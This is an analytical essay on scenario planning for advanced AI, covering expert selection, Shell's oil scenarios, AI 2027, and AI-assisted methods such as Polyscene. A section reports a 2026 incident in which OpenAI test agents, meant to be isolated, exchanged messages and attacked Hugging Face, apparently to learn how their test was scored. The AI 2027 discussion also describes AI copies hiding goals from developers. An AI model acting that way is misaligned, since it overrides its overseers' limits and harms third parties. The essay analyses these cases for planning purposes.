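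The dates for AGI that the UK office collected spanned at least 45 years, so a group's view of AGI may depend more on which AI experts it invites than on how many. It may also depend on when the group meets. Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite a 2025 review of expert predictions by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, which found that experts were still very uncertain about AGI but expected it sooner than before.

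Experts can also be too cautious. More than 70 of them contributed to the UK's 2023 scenarios, yet AI overtook the most pessimistic one within three years. The Government Office for Science had warned that quantitative forecasts often underestimate or overestimate technological progress and work better alongside qualitative insight. A facilitator who centres the capability axis on the average expert's forecast would therefore risk underestimating the pace of progress across the whole axis.

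The Ottawa organisers guarded against this by choosing extreme scenarios, but they left only one scenario between a stall and superintelligence. Evidence that experts have been too cautious is a reason to extend the range towards faster progress, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive by 2030, so the scenarios should still cover the middle of the range.

### Company staff and unpublished results

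The people best placed to know what the next AI systems can do usually work for the companies building them. The Government Office for Science observed in 2023 that many of those predicting the imminent arrival of AGI had a commercial interest in the technology, since a reputation for powerful models helps a company attract investment. Independent experts generally could not examine the systems' inner workings. A workshop organiser may have to choose between well-informed participants with a commercial interest and independent ones who know less.

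The Centre for Future Generations kept out advisers with direct industry ties, whereas the Ottawa organisers invited industry representatives. The Chatham House Rule may have encouraged these representatives to speak freely, but the summary attributes claims only to "one participant" or "some contributors", so nobody outside the room can tell whether a claim came from an intelligence analyst or an AI company. Giving each speaker's profession but not their employer would have helped, if the group was large enough to keep people anonymous.

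Cass-Beggs and da Mota are cautious about companies' claims to be on track for AGI as early as 2027, because the companies may exaggerate. They are somewhat reassured that whistleblowers, prediction markets and independent experts consider similar dates plausible. However, these sources are not entirely separate, because whistleblowers come from the same companies and people who bet on prediction markets read the same announcements as everyone else.

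Some relevant results may not be public. In Precarious Precipice, AI speeds up AI research, but experts disagree about whether progress is slowing or accelerating. A company would probably notice a change in its own research long before a ministry did. Inviting more academics would not solve this, because they would be waiting for the same publications as the officials. A company employee who knew the answer might be unable to share it, since the Chatham House Rule does not override confidentiality agreements.

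Several Ottawa participants asked for early warning of new capabilities, and some suggested designating AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that the laboratories could share information relevant to national security. The UK's AI Security Institute is a partial answer, because its staff can bring evidence from their own tests and have no product to sell. A government without such a body has to rely more on what companies choose to disclose.

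### When varied outlooks matter more than expertise

Defenders of workshops can reply that a group needs people who see the world differently more than it needs specialists. Some practitioners reviewed by Bradfield warned that experts can be reluctant to consider other developments in their own field. Koessler and Schuett also prioritized techniques that combine the views of people with different knowledge, such as technical, economic and political experts.

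The Ottawa discussions offer some support for this. Participants considered whether a rival might launch a nuclear strike to stop another state from gaining an unassailable lead through ASI. They also thought that a false belief that a country had ASI could start a conflict, and that a government might pretend to destroy its system under a treaty while secretly developing it further. Others doubted that ASI would solve problems that persist for lack of political will rather than lack of ideas. None of these points requires much technical knowledge, and a group of engineers might have missed them.

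Several participants said it was the first time that people with such different perspectives had met to discuss these subjects. One noticed that "tech people feel guilty, but intel people just engage with the risks". That difference could help a group plan for something unpleasant.

But people from different professions can share the same assumptions. The group that discussed a Chinese ASI identified no benefits, and some members called it the worst thing that could happen. The group that discussed an American ASI debated its possible benefits at length, even though the technology was the same. Canadian officials, researchers and company staff may hold similar views of China even when they disagree about AI. Someone who had worked in Beijing, or a diplomat from a country that trades heavily with both powers, might have added a more distinct perspective than another AI researcher.

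A workshop may also not be the best way to bring different views together. Koessler and Schuett give this as a reason for choosing two other techniques, but not for choosing scenario analysis. These are causal mapping, in which people draw the links between causes and consequences, and the Delphi technique, which collects and combines expert judgements. Both allow people to take part remotely and anonymously. In a workshop, a junior analyst who thinks the briefing is wrong has to say so in front of senior officials, even if a rule protects the discussion from outsiders.

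The reply is strongest when the question is how people and governments would respond to AI with given capabilities. It is much weaker when the group must judge what AI could do or whether anyone could control it. Hypercompetition and Hyperpower both depend on controllable ASI, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider highly unrealistic by 2030. A group without specialists might have found those two scenarios as credible as the others and planned for a dictator who controlled ASI, when the greater danger was that nobody could control it.

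A mixed group can still have more say than it did in Ottawa. Specialists could define the capability levels, answer factual questions, and mark the combinations they consider impossible and explain why. The officials could then add one uncertainty of their own, which for the AI Stall group would probably have been adoption. Finally, they could vote on which of the remaining combinations to study, as the UK's experts did in 2023.

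## Sudden breaks: Shell's oil scenarios and AI 2027

A group that votes on which futures to study will probably prefer the ones its members already find believable, and few people believe in a sharp break from trend before it happens. Practitioners can point out that intuitive logics became famous because planners at Royal Dutch Shell anticipated such a break, the oil shock that began in October 1973. Arab producers imposed an embargo, and the price of crude rose about fourfold within months.

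Wack (1985) gave an insider's account of Shell's scenario work in *Scenarios*. It supports the practitioners, but the planning he describes differs a good deal from the workshops most groups now run.

### The pressures Shell's planners saw

In 1965 Shell introduced a planning system that looked six years ahead and assumed existing trends would continue. Oil projects take so long to build that the company soon wanted to look further ahead. An experimental study looking ahead to the year 2000 found that the industry could not go on expanding as it had, and Shell asked a dozen of its largest companies and business sectors to look 15 years ahead. Wack, then at Shell's French company, chose two uncertainties, the supply of natural gas and whether France would open up its oil market, and combined them to get four scenarios.

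He considered this two-by-two matrix a failure, because it led only to obvious strategies that contradicted one another. But by studying how the uncertainties affected each other, he learned that some developments that looked uncertain were predetermined. His team spent the next few years looking for more predetermined developments.

Demand was one factor. Oil imports had long grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger annual increases from the mid-1970s. American oil production had peaked and gas production levelled off in 1972. Companies were not developing coal because they expected nuclear power to replace it, but there were too few nuclear plants to meet demand. Japan's economy was growing by 11 or 12 per cent a year, and its demand for oil by about 20 per cent.

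Only the Middle East could supply that much extra oil, so the planners asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia had the reserves, and an oil company would have expected it to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. But the Saudi government would then earn more than it could usefully spend. Inflation would erode the banked surplus, while oil left in the ground would keep its value. Iran could spend the money, but its reserves would start to shrink after about five years, which gave it a reason to raise prices instead of production. Wack concluded that no country had both ample reserves and ample capacity to use the income.

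The world also had almost no spare production capacity to cover a shortage. A new oil facility typically took five years to bring into service, and even a wartime crash programme would not have delivered alternative fuels before the 1980s. Higher prices would worsen a shortage for some years, because exporters that already earned enough would have a reason to pump less. The Teheran agreement, which set the producing governments' share of oil revenue, was due for renegotiation in 1975, an obvious occasion for a break.

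### Three rounds of scenarios

Seeing the break coming was easier than persuading managers to prepare for it. The planners needed three rounds.

| Round | What the planners presented | How managers responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Four scenarios: no surprises, a tripling of the producers' tax income, low growth, and more coal and nuclear power | They found nothing to act on |
| September 1972 | Three scenarios with a supply disruption in 1975, and three in which enough oil somehow appeared | Top managers adopted scenario planning, but at most a third of the main decision centres acted on it |
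| 1973 | A disruption in every main scenario, with its date, its size and governments' reactions left open | Most accepted it, and the October embargo convinced the rest |

Like a good modern set, Shell's 1971 scenarios covered a wide range, and each story was consistent. But managers who regularly risked $50 million on an exploratory well could not use them, because the scenarios presented uncertainties without giving managers any basis for judgement.

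In 1972 the planners turned their scenarios into an argument against what Shell's managers believed. They wrote three based on those beliefs and showed what would have to happen for each to come true. The best known needed three miracles: explorers would have to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, producers would have to pump as much as consumers wanted, and nothing could go wrong, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's own exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30 per cent for each province. Even with only three provinces, the chance of finding enough in all of them would be under 3 per cent if the results were independent.

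The 1973 set also contained two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Wack's team did not believe in these scenarios, but used them to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a break that failed to arrive. Any ministry should make the same estimate before it spends money preparing for an AI take-off.

Shell's planners expected the oil disruption in 1975, but it came in 1973. The error did little harm because by then they had stopped relying on a date and were simulating the shock before, during and after an economic downturn.

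The need for three rounds is a problem for AI scenario planning. The UK government built one set of scenarios in 2023 and revised it in 2026. At that rate, a third version would appear in 2029, a year before the scenarios end.

### Did the scenarios change what Shell did?

Wack admits that the 1972 scenarios had little effect, comparing them to water on a stone. He is less specific about the effect of the 1973 set. He reports that Shell gave its national companies more freedom to make their own decisions, and so adjusted faster to the turbulence that followed. But his article does not name any refinery that Shell cancelled or tanker it chose not to order because of a scenario. The embargo also began so soon after the last round of scenarios that its effect is hard to separate from the planners'.

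Historians have been more sceptical. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a study of the company's scenario archives, argues that management writers turned the scenarios into a myth, and that economic historians on Shell's payroll helped make them a global brand. It interprets the scenarios partly as tools of influence. Shell used them to present oil companies as guardians of a stable world economy. It also showed the first ones to British and American policymakers to warn them about OPEC, the oil producers' organisation.

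The warning signs were also no secret. According to *Ghost in a Shell*, the head of Shell told the British prime minister in 1971 that Middle Eastern reserves were declining, and President Nixon acknowledged a coming fuel shortage in 1972. This makes the foresight less remarkable but does not count against the method. Shell's planners combined figures that most oil companies could have seen and worked out what the producers would do.

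Evidence from other organisations is limited. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and found little compelling evidence for its claimed benefits. Only one study had measured how scenario use related to an organisation's performance. It linked scenario use to higher profits in British water supply and IT consulting, though the results for water companies were mixed. The link may also exist because profitable firms have more money to spend on planners.

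The Shell case therefore shows that a small team can identify a coming break at least a year ahead. It is much weaker evidence that a company will act on the warning.

### How often scenarios contain a break

If Shell's success came from the method, other scenario studies should often contain discontinuities too. In their 2005 paper *The future shocks*, Philip van Notten, A. M. Sleegers and Marjolein van Asselt examined 22 scenario studies and found that 11 contained no discontinuity.

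According to the European Environment Agency, ten of the other 11 used an intuitive process, which relies on group sessions and qualitative knowledge, and only one used a formal process. None of the model-based studies in the sample included a discontinuity. Seven of the 11 aimed to raise awareness, and four aimed to show where people could influence the future.

This favours workshops over models, which tend to carry existing relationships forward. But it does not show that workshops usually produce breaks, because some of the 11 studies without one may also have been intuitive, and 22 studies is a small sample. A review by an American national security commission in 1999, two years before the attacks of 11 September, was less encouraging. It examined 20 scenario studies, 11 of which followed Shell's approach closely or used a variant of it, and found that all 20 mostly extended current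 concerns.

One explanation is that the method itself filters out sudden breaks. The European Environment Agency cites Postma and Liebl, who argued in 2005 that groups using two driving forces as axes discard surprising combinations as illogical. Their remedies include building scenarios from trends instead, and asking what would have to happen for an unlikely future to come about. Morphological analysis carries the same risk, because a group may strike out combinations that are merely unfamiliar.

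Another explanation concerns the people who commission the work. In his doctoral thesis, *Writing on the Wall*, van Notten (2005) argued that scenario practice handles discontinuity less well than the theory promises. He found that organisations would do better to foster a "culture of curiosity" about the future than simply to order a study. Shell had something like this culture, since it paid for several years of work that at first gave its managers nothing they could use.

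Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, adds that standard risk analysis focuses people on what they can already support with evidence. Assessors therefore tend to miss the most extreme possibilities, which have the least evidence.

### Where AI scenario sets put the take-off

By this standard, AI scenario sets do well. Most of them include a take-off, though they treat it in different ways.

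| Exercise | Where a take-off appears |
|---|---|
| Centre for Future Generations, 2025 | One of five scenarios, but a sudden take-off is not among the nine core parameters |
| Ottawa workshop, 2025 | Three of five scenarios assume superintelligence by 2030 |
| UK, 2026 | One of five scenarios, with a separate exercise for testing plans against shocks |
| OECD, 2026 | One of four capability paths, in which progress accelerates |
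| *AI 2027*, 2025 | The whole story |

The Government Office for Science defines its top trajectory as one in which progress has accelerated rapidly by 2030. That could mean faster progress from now on, or several ordinary years followed by a sudden jump. In the second case, a department might see events in 2028 match the Augmented Growth scenario, conclude that it was in that scenario, and be unprepared for the jump a few months later.

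The office does allow for this by telling readers that the world could move from one scenario into another. It also suggests using the scenarios to test plans against unanticipated shocks. A shock exercise is probably better for a sudden jump, because participants can start from any scenario and do not need a believable story leading to the break, although somebody still has to think of the shock.

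The Centre for Future Generations gives the most precise definition of a break. In its "discontinuous take-off", a leading developer goes from automating half of its AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. The Centre left this possibility out of its core parameters because it thought the main effect would be a higher chance that AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. That view of the effects seems too narrow, because a government with three weeks to respond could not negotiate a treaty, pass a law or train an inspector, even if the AI did what its developers wanted.

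### AI 2027 as a single dated story

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, is mainly about the take-off. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had written a similar year-by-year story in 2021, and the Centre for Future Generations took ideas from it about what to track, such as the supply of computing power.

AI 2027 was written one period at a time, by asking at each point what would plausibly happen next. Separate forecasts of computing power, AI capabilities, the speed of take-off, AI systems' goals and security support the story. The project also included about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the roles of governments, companies and AI systems, and comments from more than 100 people. The method combined models with judgement, which may be why it produced a discontinuity when the model-based studies in van Notten's sample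 had not.

AI 2027 describes a feedback loop in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to do AI research, and each new system speeds up the work on the next. The scenario expresses this as a multiplier, which compares the company's progress on algorithms with what its human researchers would achieve alone. The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027. In March 2027 the company has an AI that codes better than any human, and the multiplier reaches 4. By September it is about 50, so a year's progress takes roughly a week. Superintelligence follows around the end of the year.

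The multiplier stays far below the raw amount of AI labour because experiments still need computing power, and the company's supply is limited. A sceptic can therefore identify exactly where they disagree with the scenario. Someone who thinks experiments are a tighter bottleneck than AI 2027 assumes, for example, could accept everything up to March 2027 and reject the rest. The UK's Take-Off scenario also relies on automated research, but gives readers fewer specific assumptions to dispute.

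The dates also made the story easy to grade against events. The authors later estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace they had described, and a later grading put it nearer 75 per cent. If the whole story slowed to those rates, the superhuman coder would arrive between autumn 2027 and spring 2028, and superintelligence between late 2028 and spring 2029.

This is a respectable result for a story that many readers thought absurdly fast. Anyone who had dismissed it and planned for the UK's 2023 AI Disappoints scenario would have been much further from what happened. But the grades cover only the part before the take-off, when progress mostly followed existing trends, so they cannot show whether the multiplier will go from 4 to 50 in six months. Forecasts often look good until the trend breaks, as Wack argued from the record of leading American economic forecasters.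 They did well for more than half of the period after 1970 but made four large errors, mostly around recessions and sudden changes in inflation. In 1981 five prominent forecasters expected growth of about 2 per cent the following year, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent.

Telling a single story limits the range of futures a scenario can cover. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the company races on and loses control of its AI, and in the other it slows down and keeps control. Both endings follow the same acceleration, so neither helps a city council that wants to plan for slow progress. *AI 2027* also has no version in which China leads or open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

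Detail can also mislead. Each added event makes a story less likely, but the European Environment Agency cites psychological research suggesting that people often find more detailed scenarios more credible. A reader who remembers a month, a company and a multiplier from AI 2027 may forget that its authors regarded 2027 as only one plausible year.

A scenario set and a dated story can make up for each other's weaknesses. A ministry could keep the five UK scenarios to cover a range of futures, and add a month-by-month account of how the world might get from Augmented Growth to Take-Off. Writing the account would require a few people who understand AI research, and they would need to update it whenever one of its dates passed.

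### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

An event in the summer of 2026 partly tests both approaches. On 15 June, the Government Office for Science published its revised scenarios, which described rogue AI systems coordinating many instances of themselves in a 2030 world with strong open models.

Less than four weeks later, between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published an independent investigation in August. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack.

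The office was right about the kind of event. Many copies of an AI system worked together outside their developer's limits and attacked a real target. Before July, a civil servant could easily have dismissed the passage as science fiction.

The scenario got the setting wrong in several ways. The incident happened in 2026, not 2030. The agents came from a leading closed developer that was testing them on its own systems, rather than spreading from an open model that anyone could download. Their aim also seems to have been narrower than "rogue" suggests, since METR judged that they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. A department that treated such incidents as a danger of open models would have monitored the wrong companies.

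*AI 2027* came closer to the actual location. Its most dangerous system consists of hundreds of thousands of copies working together inside the leading company, on closed models, and against the company's instructions. But that system has long-term goals of its own and hides them from its developers, and METR reported nothing similar at OpenAI. The resemblance supports the story's attention to what happens inside AI companies before a release, but not its ending, in which humans lose control.

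The incident fits better among what Wack called accidents than among take-offs. It involved no sudden jump in capability, and accidents are events that an experienced manager expects even though nobody can predict when they will happen. Wack compared them to typhoons in the Philippines, where builders know that a storm will test the roof but not when. The UK office similarly warned in its main findings that AI systems outside human control could do serious harm without any dramatic improvement in capability. Departments would have been better prepared if the office had included such an incident in every scenario, as a predetermined element, instead of linking it to open models.

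### Which methods suit a break

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), researchers at RAND reviewed how people try to anticipate AGI. They disclose that language models drafted most of the text and that human researchers directed, checked and revised it.

They are skeptical of forecasts of dates. Too few forecasts in the field can yet be judged right or wrong, and leading benchmarks often reach their limits within two years. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. Rewording such a question can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years.

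Sarma and colleagues recommend using scenarios to prepare for a sudden break and frequent monitoring to detect one. On this view, a workshop can prepare a ministry for an AI take-off but is unsuited to detecting it. They argue that governments should plan for AGI as defence planners do for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing on how likely it is. To detect a break, they want governments to track many indicators in real time and look for discontinuities as well as extending trends. Annual assessments would be too slow if the most powerful systems arrived in the late 2020s.

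They propose two concrete triggers for reconsidering any plan that assumes slow progress: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI systems that substantially automate more than half of AI research. The second could come soon, judging by Anthropic's figures. The share of its research that Claude "led" rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, and another rise of that size would take it past half by early 2027. However, Claude itself rated the work, and research that an AI leads under human supervision may not count as substantially automated.

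The second trigger, the automation of half of research, has a more serious problem. The Centre for Future Generations defined a sudden take-off as one that starts at this point and ends in superintelligence within a month. If a take-off happens this way, a government that waited for the trigger would have less than a month left. It would need a lower threshold, perhaps a quarter, and would have to prepare its response before anyone reached that threshold. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI companies are best placed to measure the automation of their own research but may be reluctant to share the figures, so outsiders could find out late that the threshold had been crossed.

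### Does AI have pressures like those Shell saw?

Shell's planners could call the oil shock inevitable because several pressures pointed the same way. AI has some equivalents, but they are uneven.

| What Shell's planners had | Nearest equivalent for an AI take-off |
|---|---|
| Demand rising towards a known limit on supply | Growing computing power and investment, with no known level at which progress must accelerate |
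| Producers with a clear interest in pumping less | Companies and states with a clear interest in automating research, and little reason to slow down alone |
| Supply that would take years to adjust | Laws, inspectors and training that would take years to adjust |
| A renegotiation due in 1975 | No scheduled occasion |

Shell's oil scenarios and AI 2027 are most alike in the interests they describe. Anyone can see why a company would use AI to speed up its own research, just as anyone could see why Iran would want higher oil prices. Governments also adjust slowly in both.

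The comparison fails in the first row, because Shell's team could rule out continued calm by adding up barrels of oil, and nobody has a comparable calculation for AI. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in computing power, investment and the returns from larger models have real predictive value. These trends are reasons to expect continued growth, but they don't show that growth must turn into a take-off. That depends on how far automated research would speed up progress before computing power or something else held it back. Experts at the same organisations, with similar training and the same data, reach very different conclusions about how soon AGI will come.

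Slow construction made the oil shock worse, because nobody could quickly replace the missing supply. In AI, the years needed to build chip factories and power stations could instead delay or prevent a take-off.

So a planning group should keep a take-off as a critical uncertainty and include it in only some scenarios. It has no good reason to write one into every scenario, the way Wack's team did with the oil disruption in 1973. The group does have enough evidence to treat it as predetermined that serious accidents with AI agents will happen and that governments will take longer to respond than AI companies take to release their next system.

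## Faster scenario work at Fazer and Unum

If scenarios about AI go out of date quickly, the obvious answer is to produce them faster. In *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios*, Ramírez, Lang and colleagues (2025) describe a process they used at Fazer, a Finnish food company, and Unum Ltd., the UK business of an American insurer. They contrast it with exercises in which managers wait six months or more for useful insights. Fazer had its first scenarios within two months, and Unum within about two and a half.

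Ramírez, Lang, Köhler and Mennell are reporting on their own method. The first two teach it at the University of Oxford, while Köhler works for Fazer and Mennell for Unum. Fazer was mostly concerned about its raw materials, and Unum about the British job market, which AI might change. Neither company was planning for frontier AI as such.

### Starting from what managers already assume

The process begins with what Ramírez and colleagues call the "ghost scenario", the assumptions about the future that underlie a company's current strategy. The company may never have written them down. Oulu's participants listed 146 driving forces, but here the planners choose three to five assumptions and build scenarios in which those assumptions turn out to be wrong.

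| Step | Part played by people | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the users and uses | Planners consult top management | None |
| 2. Define the ghost scenario | Planners draw on company documents and discussions with managers | None |
| 3. Choose three to five assumptions to challenge | Top management confirms the choice | None |
| 4. Research how each might turn out | A workshop checks the results | Supports the research |
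| 5. Develop the scenarios | A workshop checks them | Supports the writing |
| 6. Make sure the users use them | Planners coordinate with top management | Supports the presentation |

Fazer wanted to prepare for events that were hard to foresee and to bring new ideas to its annual strategy discussions. Its planners first asked what would happen if sales or profit margins fell sharply, but found these questions too focused on the company. They then asked about the outside world, for example whether the supply of raw materials could change. Interviews with senior managers produced 15 assumptions, which the planners and the management team intended to narrow to three or four.

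At the end of March 2024, 20 senior staff from purchasing, research, marketing, finance and other departments met for two days to work on eight of the 15. The team then used language models to explore the results and expand 200- to 300-word descriptions into fuller stories. It also asked the models why each future might be implausible. A month after the workshop it had about six scenarios, and it later dropped a few that were not distinctive or relevant enough.

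The main benefit that Ramírez and colleagues report is a change in how Fazer's managers saw climate change. The managers had treated it mostly as a matter of cutting emissions. One scenario, in which countermeasures failed and crops suffered, made them consider the effects on suppliers, customers and Fazer's own operations. Each of Fazer's businesses then had to set out the main issues it would face in each scenario.

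Unum sells income protection and other employee benefits, so its business depends on how many people have jobs and what the state provides. It began its scenario work in January 2025 and needed scenarios by mid-March, in time to test a 2030 strategy due to go to the board in May. A recent survey and interviews showed that its executives mostly expected current trends to continue, with moderate disruption to jobs from AI. The strategy team sorted these assumptions into 15 topics, used language models to find sources on each, and read the sources.

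In February, Unum's specialists met for a day with public affairs consultants and an executive who had recently worked for a competitor. Groups received cards with opposing claims, such as that AI would create high-skilled jobs or that it would displace many workers. They worked out chains of events that could lead to particular outcomes by 2040, and merged the chains that overlapped.

The final set contained the ghost scenario and three alternatives. They differed in whether AI mainly replaced jobs or created better ones, and in how far the government intervened in the labour market. A language model wrote each scenario as a story about life in the UK in 2040, and the team used AI to make three-minute videos. Ramírez and colleagues report that the videos helped executives grasp the differences quickly, and that the exercise clarified how the uncertainties might affect their decisions.

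They do not name a decision that either company changed. Unum's two uncertainties may also be linked, because heavy job losses would pressure any government to intervene.

### How much time did AI save?

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that generative AI cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50 per cent at Fazer and 40 per cent at Unum. The saving on the whole exercise must have been smaller, because these figures leave out the interviews, the workshops and the meetings with executives. They also include time saved on the videos, which the companies would not have made without AI. Neither company ran a similar exercise by hand for comparison.

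Much of the speed probably came from the narrower scope. Groups could work fast before they had language models. The Oulu team, for example, wrote twelve scenarios in four months in 2020. A decade earlier, the consulting firm BCG had set out to produce strategically valuable scenarios within several weeks. It believed this would work only if senior managers helped to shape them.

Shortening a scenario project helps only a little in keeping up with AI. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it still grows about 1.5-fold during a ten-week exercise, and far more before the next revision. Revising every year instead of every three would cut the growth between revisions from about 500-fold to 8-fold. The faster process is therefore most useful for AI if it leads a company to repeat the exercise every year. Fazer's annual strategy discussions would be a good time to do this, but Ramírez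 and colleagues describe only one round at each company.

### Letting a language model write the scenarios

Other organisations have given language models more of the work. In OECD OPSI's *Instant Scenarios*, two staff at the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation explain how they prepared for strategy meetings when they had "minutes, not weeks". They spent about half their time describing their organisation, its partners and outside factors such as elections. The rest consisted of seven prompts:

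1. Study this background.
2. List the organisation's most important objectives.
3. List changes among its partners and decision makers that could disrupt those objectives.
4. List the most surprising and important changes in the wider world that could do so.
5. Combine these into four contrasting stories with catchy names.
6. Write two strategic questions for each story.
7. Put everything in a table.

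OECD OPSI warns that "AI writes for you; it doesn't think for you", and that only experienced futurists should try this. But the third, fourth and fifth prompts ask the model to do much of the thinking a workshop would do. The model proposes the driving forces and groups them, and nobody ranks them by impact and uncertainty. A user can correct each answer before going on, though someone with only minutes to spare probably won't correct much. The two staff thought the results were adequate for informal internal discussions, but not for official publications without thorough review.

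In *Co-Creating the Future with AI*, Persson, Amann and colleagues left more of the choices to the participants. They ran a workshop on the future of recycling for ten managers of a municipal energy and environmental company in the Swedish city of Borås. The managers had identified the trends at an earlier meeting. In two groups, they chose one outcome under each of seven headings, such as whether energy would be cheap or scarce and who would be responsible for waste. There were 288 possible combinations. A facilitator turned each group's choices into a prompt for ChatGPT, which wrote the scenarios while the managers listened to a presentation.

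The opening of one scenario, set in 2045, mostly restates the group's choices in full sentences. Materials have become more complex, people reuse more products and recycling has become easier, but the passage barely explains how these changes happened. The managers had chosen an end state, which gave the software no causes to write up. At Unum, by contrast, the participants worked out chains of events before the model started writing.

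Practitioners can also ask language models for causes, with mixed results. In IARAN's *Humans and machines, imagining futures together*, a practitioner asked Claude how forces such as climate change and political instability could develop over five years. The answers were not useful enough, so the practitioner wrote new ones and had to link them into chains by hand. Newer models might well do better.

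### Polyscene: scenarios from a list of possible events

A logic-based program can generate the causes without a language model, by searching through rules that an analyst has written. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) present such a program in *Polyscene*, and argue that workshops consider too few factors, reflect their experts' biases and cannot be repeated whenever conditions change.

The analyst first lists the events that could happen, with the conditions each one requires and the effects it has. The analyst also records what each actor wants, what the organisation is concerned about, and which outcome it expects. A "budget" limits the number of events in a story. The program then looks for sequences of events that pass four tests:

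- **Consistency:** the story never combines facts that the analyst has marked as incompatible.
- **Relevance:** at least one of the organisation's concerns ends up different from how it started.
- **Challenge:** the outcome differs from the one the organisation expects.
- **Plausibility:** actors have a reason for what they do, such as pursuing their own aims or replying to someone else, and the events are causally connected.

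Many sequences lead to the same outcome, so the program keeps one for each. It does not rank them by likelihood.

Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's problem in 1972. The outcome depends on whether the oil cartel stays united and whether war breaks out. The rules allow 14 sequences of zero to three events, and the program returns two scenarios. In one, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel and the cartel imposes an embargo. In the other, the cartel splits and the American economy grows. Because the researchers based the events on what happened in 1973, the example shows how the program works but not whether it could have anticipated the embargo.

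They also tested the program on wars between China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. They used news reports and other records to describe relations on 1 January 2021, ran the program with a limit of five events, and compared the results with what happened over the next five years. They did not compare the program with a workshop or a language model.

The program produced eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 possible pairs of countries went to war. Three of those five pairs fought in reality: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. None of the other ten pairs did. A random choice of five pairs would include all three wars only about 2 per cent of the time.

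Most of this result came from the starting data, which already listed seven pairs of countries as tense or hostile, including all three that later fought. The program kept five of the seven pairs, and a random choice of five would have included all three wars 29 per cent of the time. Abdelwahed and colleagues also chose the six countries after the wars had happened. Some of the stories are odd too. In one, Ukraine asks Iran for help before Russia invades, although the same data list Iran as hostile to Ukraine.

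A second test, on shipping routes, showed gaps in the program's rules. The program included the diversion of container ships away from the Red Sea that began in December 2023, but attributed it to a blocked canal instead of attacks on ships. It missed the factory stoppages that followed, because a stoppage needed more than five events. It also could not reproduce a shipping company's decision to move cargo across Panama by rail, because the rules didn't include a railway.

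The program produced the war scenarios in about eight seconds, and an analyst can update the starting data and rerun it at any time. This would suit AI very well if the possible events stayed the same. Abdelwahed and colleagues could base the war scenarios on an established classification of how states behave towards one another. AI has no equally settled list of possible events, and any list would need new entries as systems became capable of new things. For example, rules written in early 2026 could have produced the Hugging Face attack only if an analyst had thought to include AI agents working together against their developer's instructions.

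### Can a language model describe a frontier that has moved?

A language model doesn't need a list of events, but most of what it can draw on comes from text written before its training ended. If its training ended a year ago, that text would miss about three doublings of METR's time horizon at the recent rate. The model could then write a scenario for 2030 in which AI does things it can already do.

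Planners can partly fix this by giving the model recent documents or letting it search the web. A model with old training data can also still make sensible judgements about later events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) compared language models with people on questions from two quarters of a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The best models appeared to beat the general crowd, which models had struggled to approach a year earlier, but they did significantly worse than expert forecasters. Models have improved since. Language models have also improved human forecasters' accuracy, by 23 per cent in research cited in *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024).

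These results concern precise questions with checkable answers. Scenario writers also need to know which questions to ask, and neither a language model nor an outside academic can find a company's unpublished results.

A model that searches for material on the future of AI will also find the same well-known scenarios as everyone else, so several companies that ask for surprising futures could easily receive versions of *AI 2027*. How people choose between drafts may make this worse. *Reasoning Beyond the Obvious* (2025) evaluated financial scenarios from a range of language models and found that plausibility and usefulness for decisions often went together, with a correlation of 0.72 for one model. A group that keeps the drafts that look most useful may therefore discard the strangest ones, which are the hardest for it to think of unaided.

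### What managers lose if they skip the argument

Language models speed up research, drafting and illustration, but people then have to check the results. Fazer asked outside experts to review its descriptions, and Unum's team went back to the original documents. Managers' time is much harder to save. Fazer's workshop alone took 20 senior staff two days each, or 40 working days in total, and a faster first draft does not shorten that discussion.

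A company could cut those days by inviting fewer people, but it might then ignore the scenarios. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, argue that Shell's first scenarios failed because a small group of central planners wrote them without involving enough top leaders. Later sets belonged more to senior managers and had far more influence, even if they were "perhaps less brilliant or farsighted". Wack himself thought the first set failed because it gave managers nothing to act on. Both explanations could be true, since managers who had helped write the scenarios would probably have asked for something they could use.

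Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe an American water utility whose planners wrote varied scenarios and handed them to operational managers, most of whom did not know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few wanted to take part. A language model would have produced the scenarios sooner, but most of the managers still would not have known how to use them.

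However, taking part in scenario planning does not guarantee that it leads to action. At an American transport company, senior managers had lively discussions while building scenarios about electric trucks, but were reluctant to present them to the company's top executives. They worried that the scenarios would seem like fiction to people who expected evidence and data. Scenarios about advanced AI would face this problem even more often, and executives might dismiss them even more readily if they learned that software had written them.

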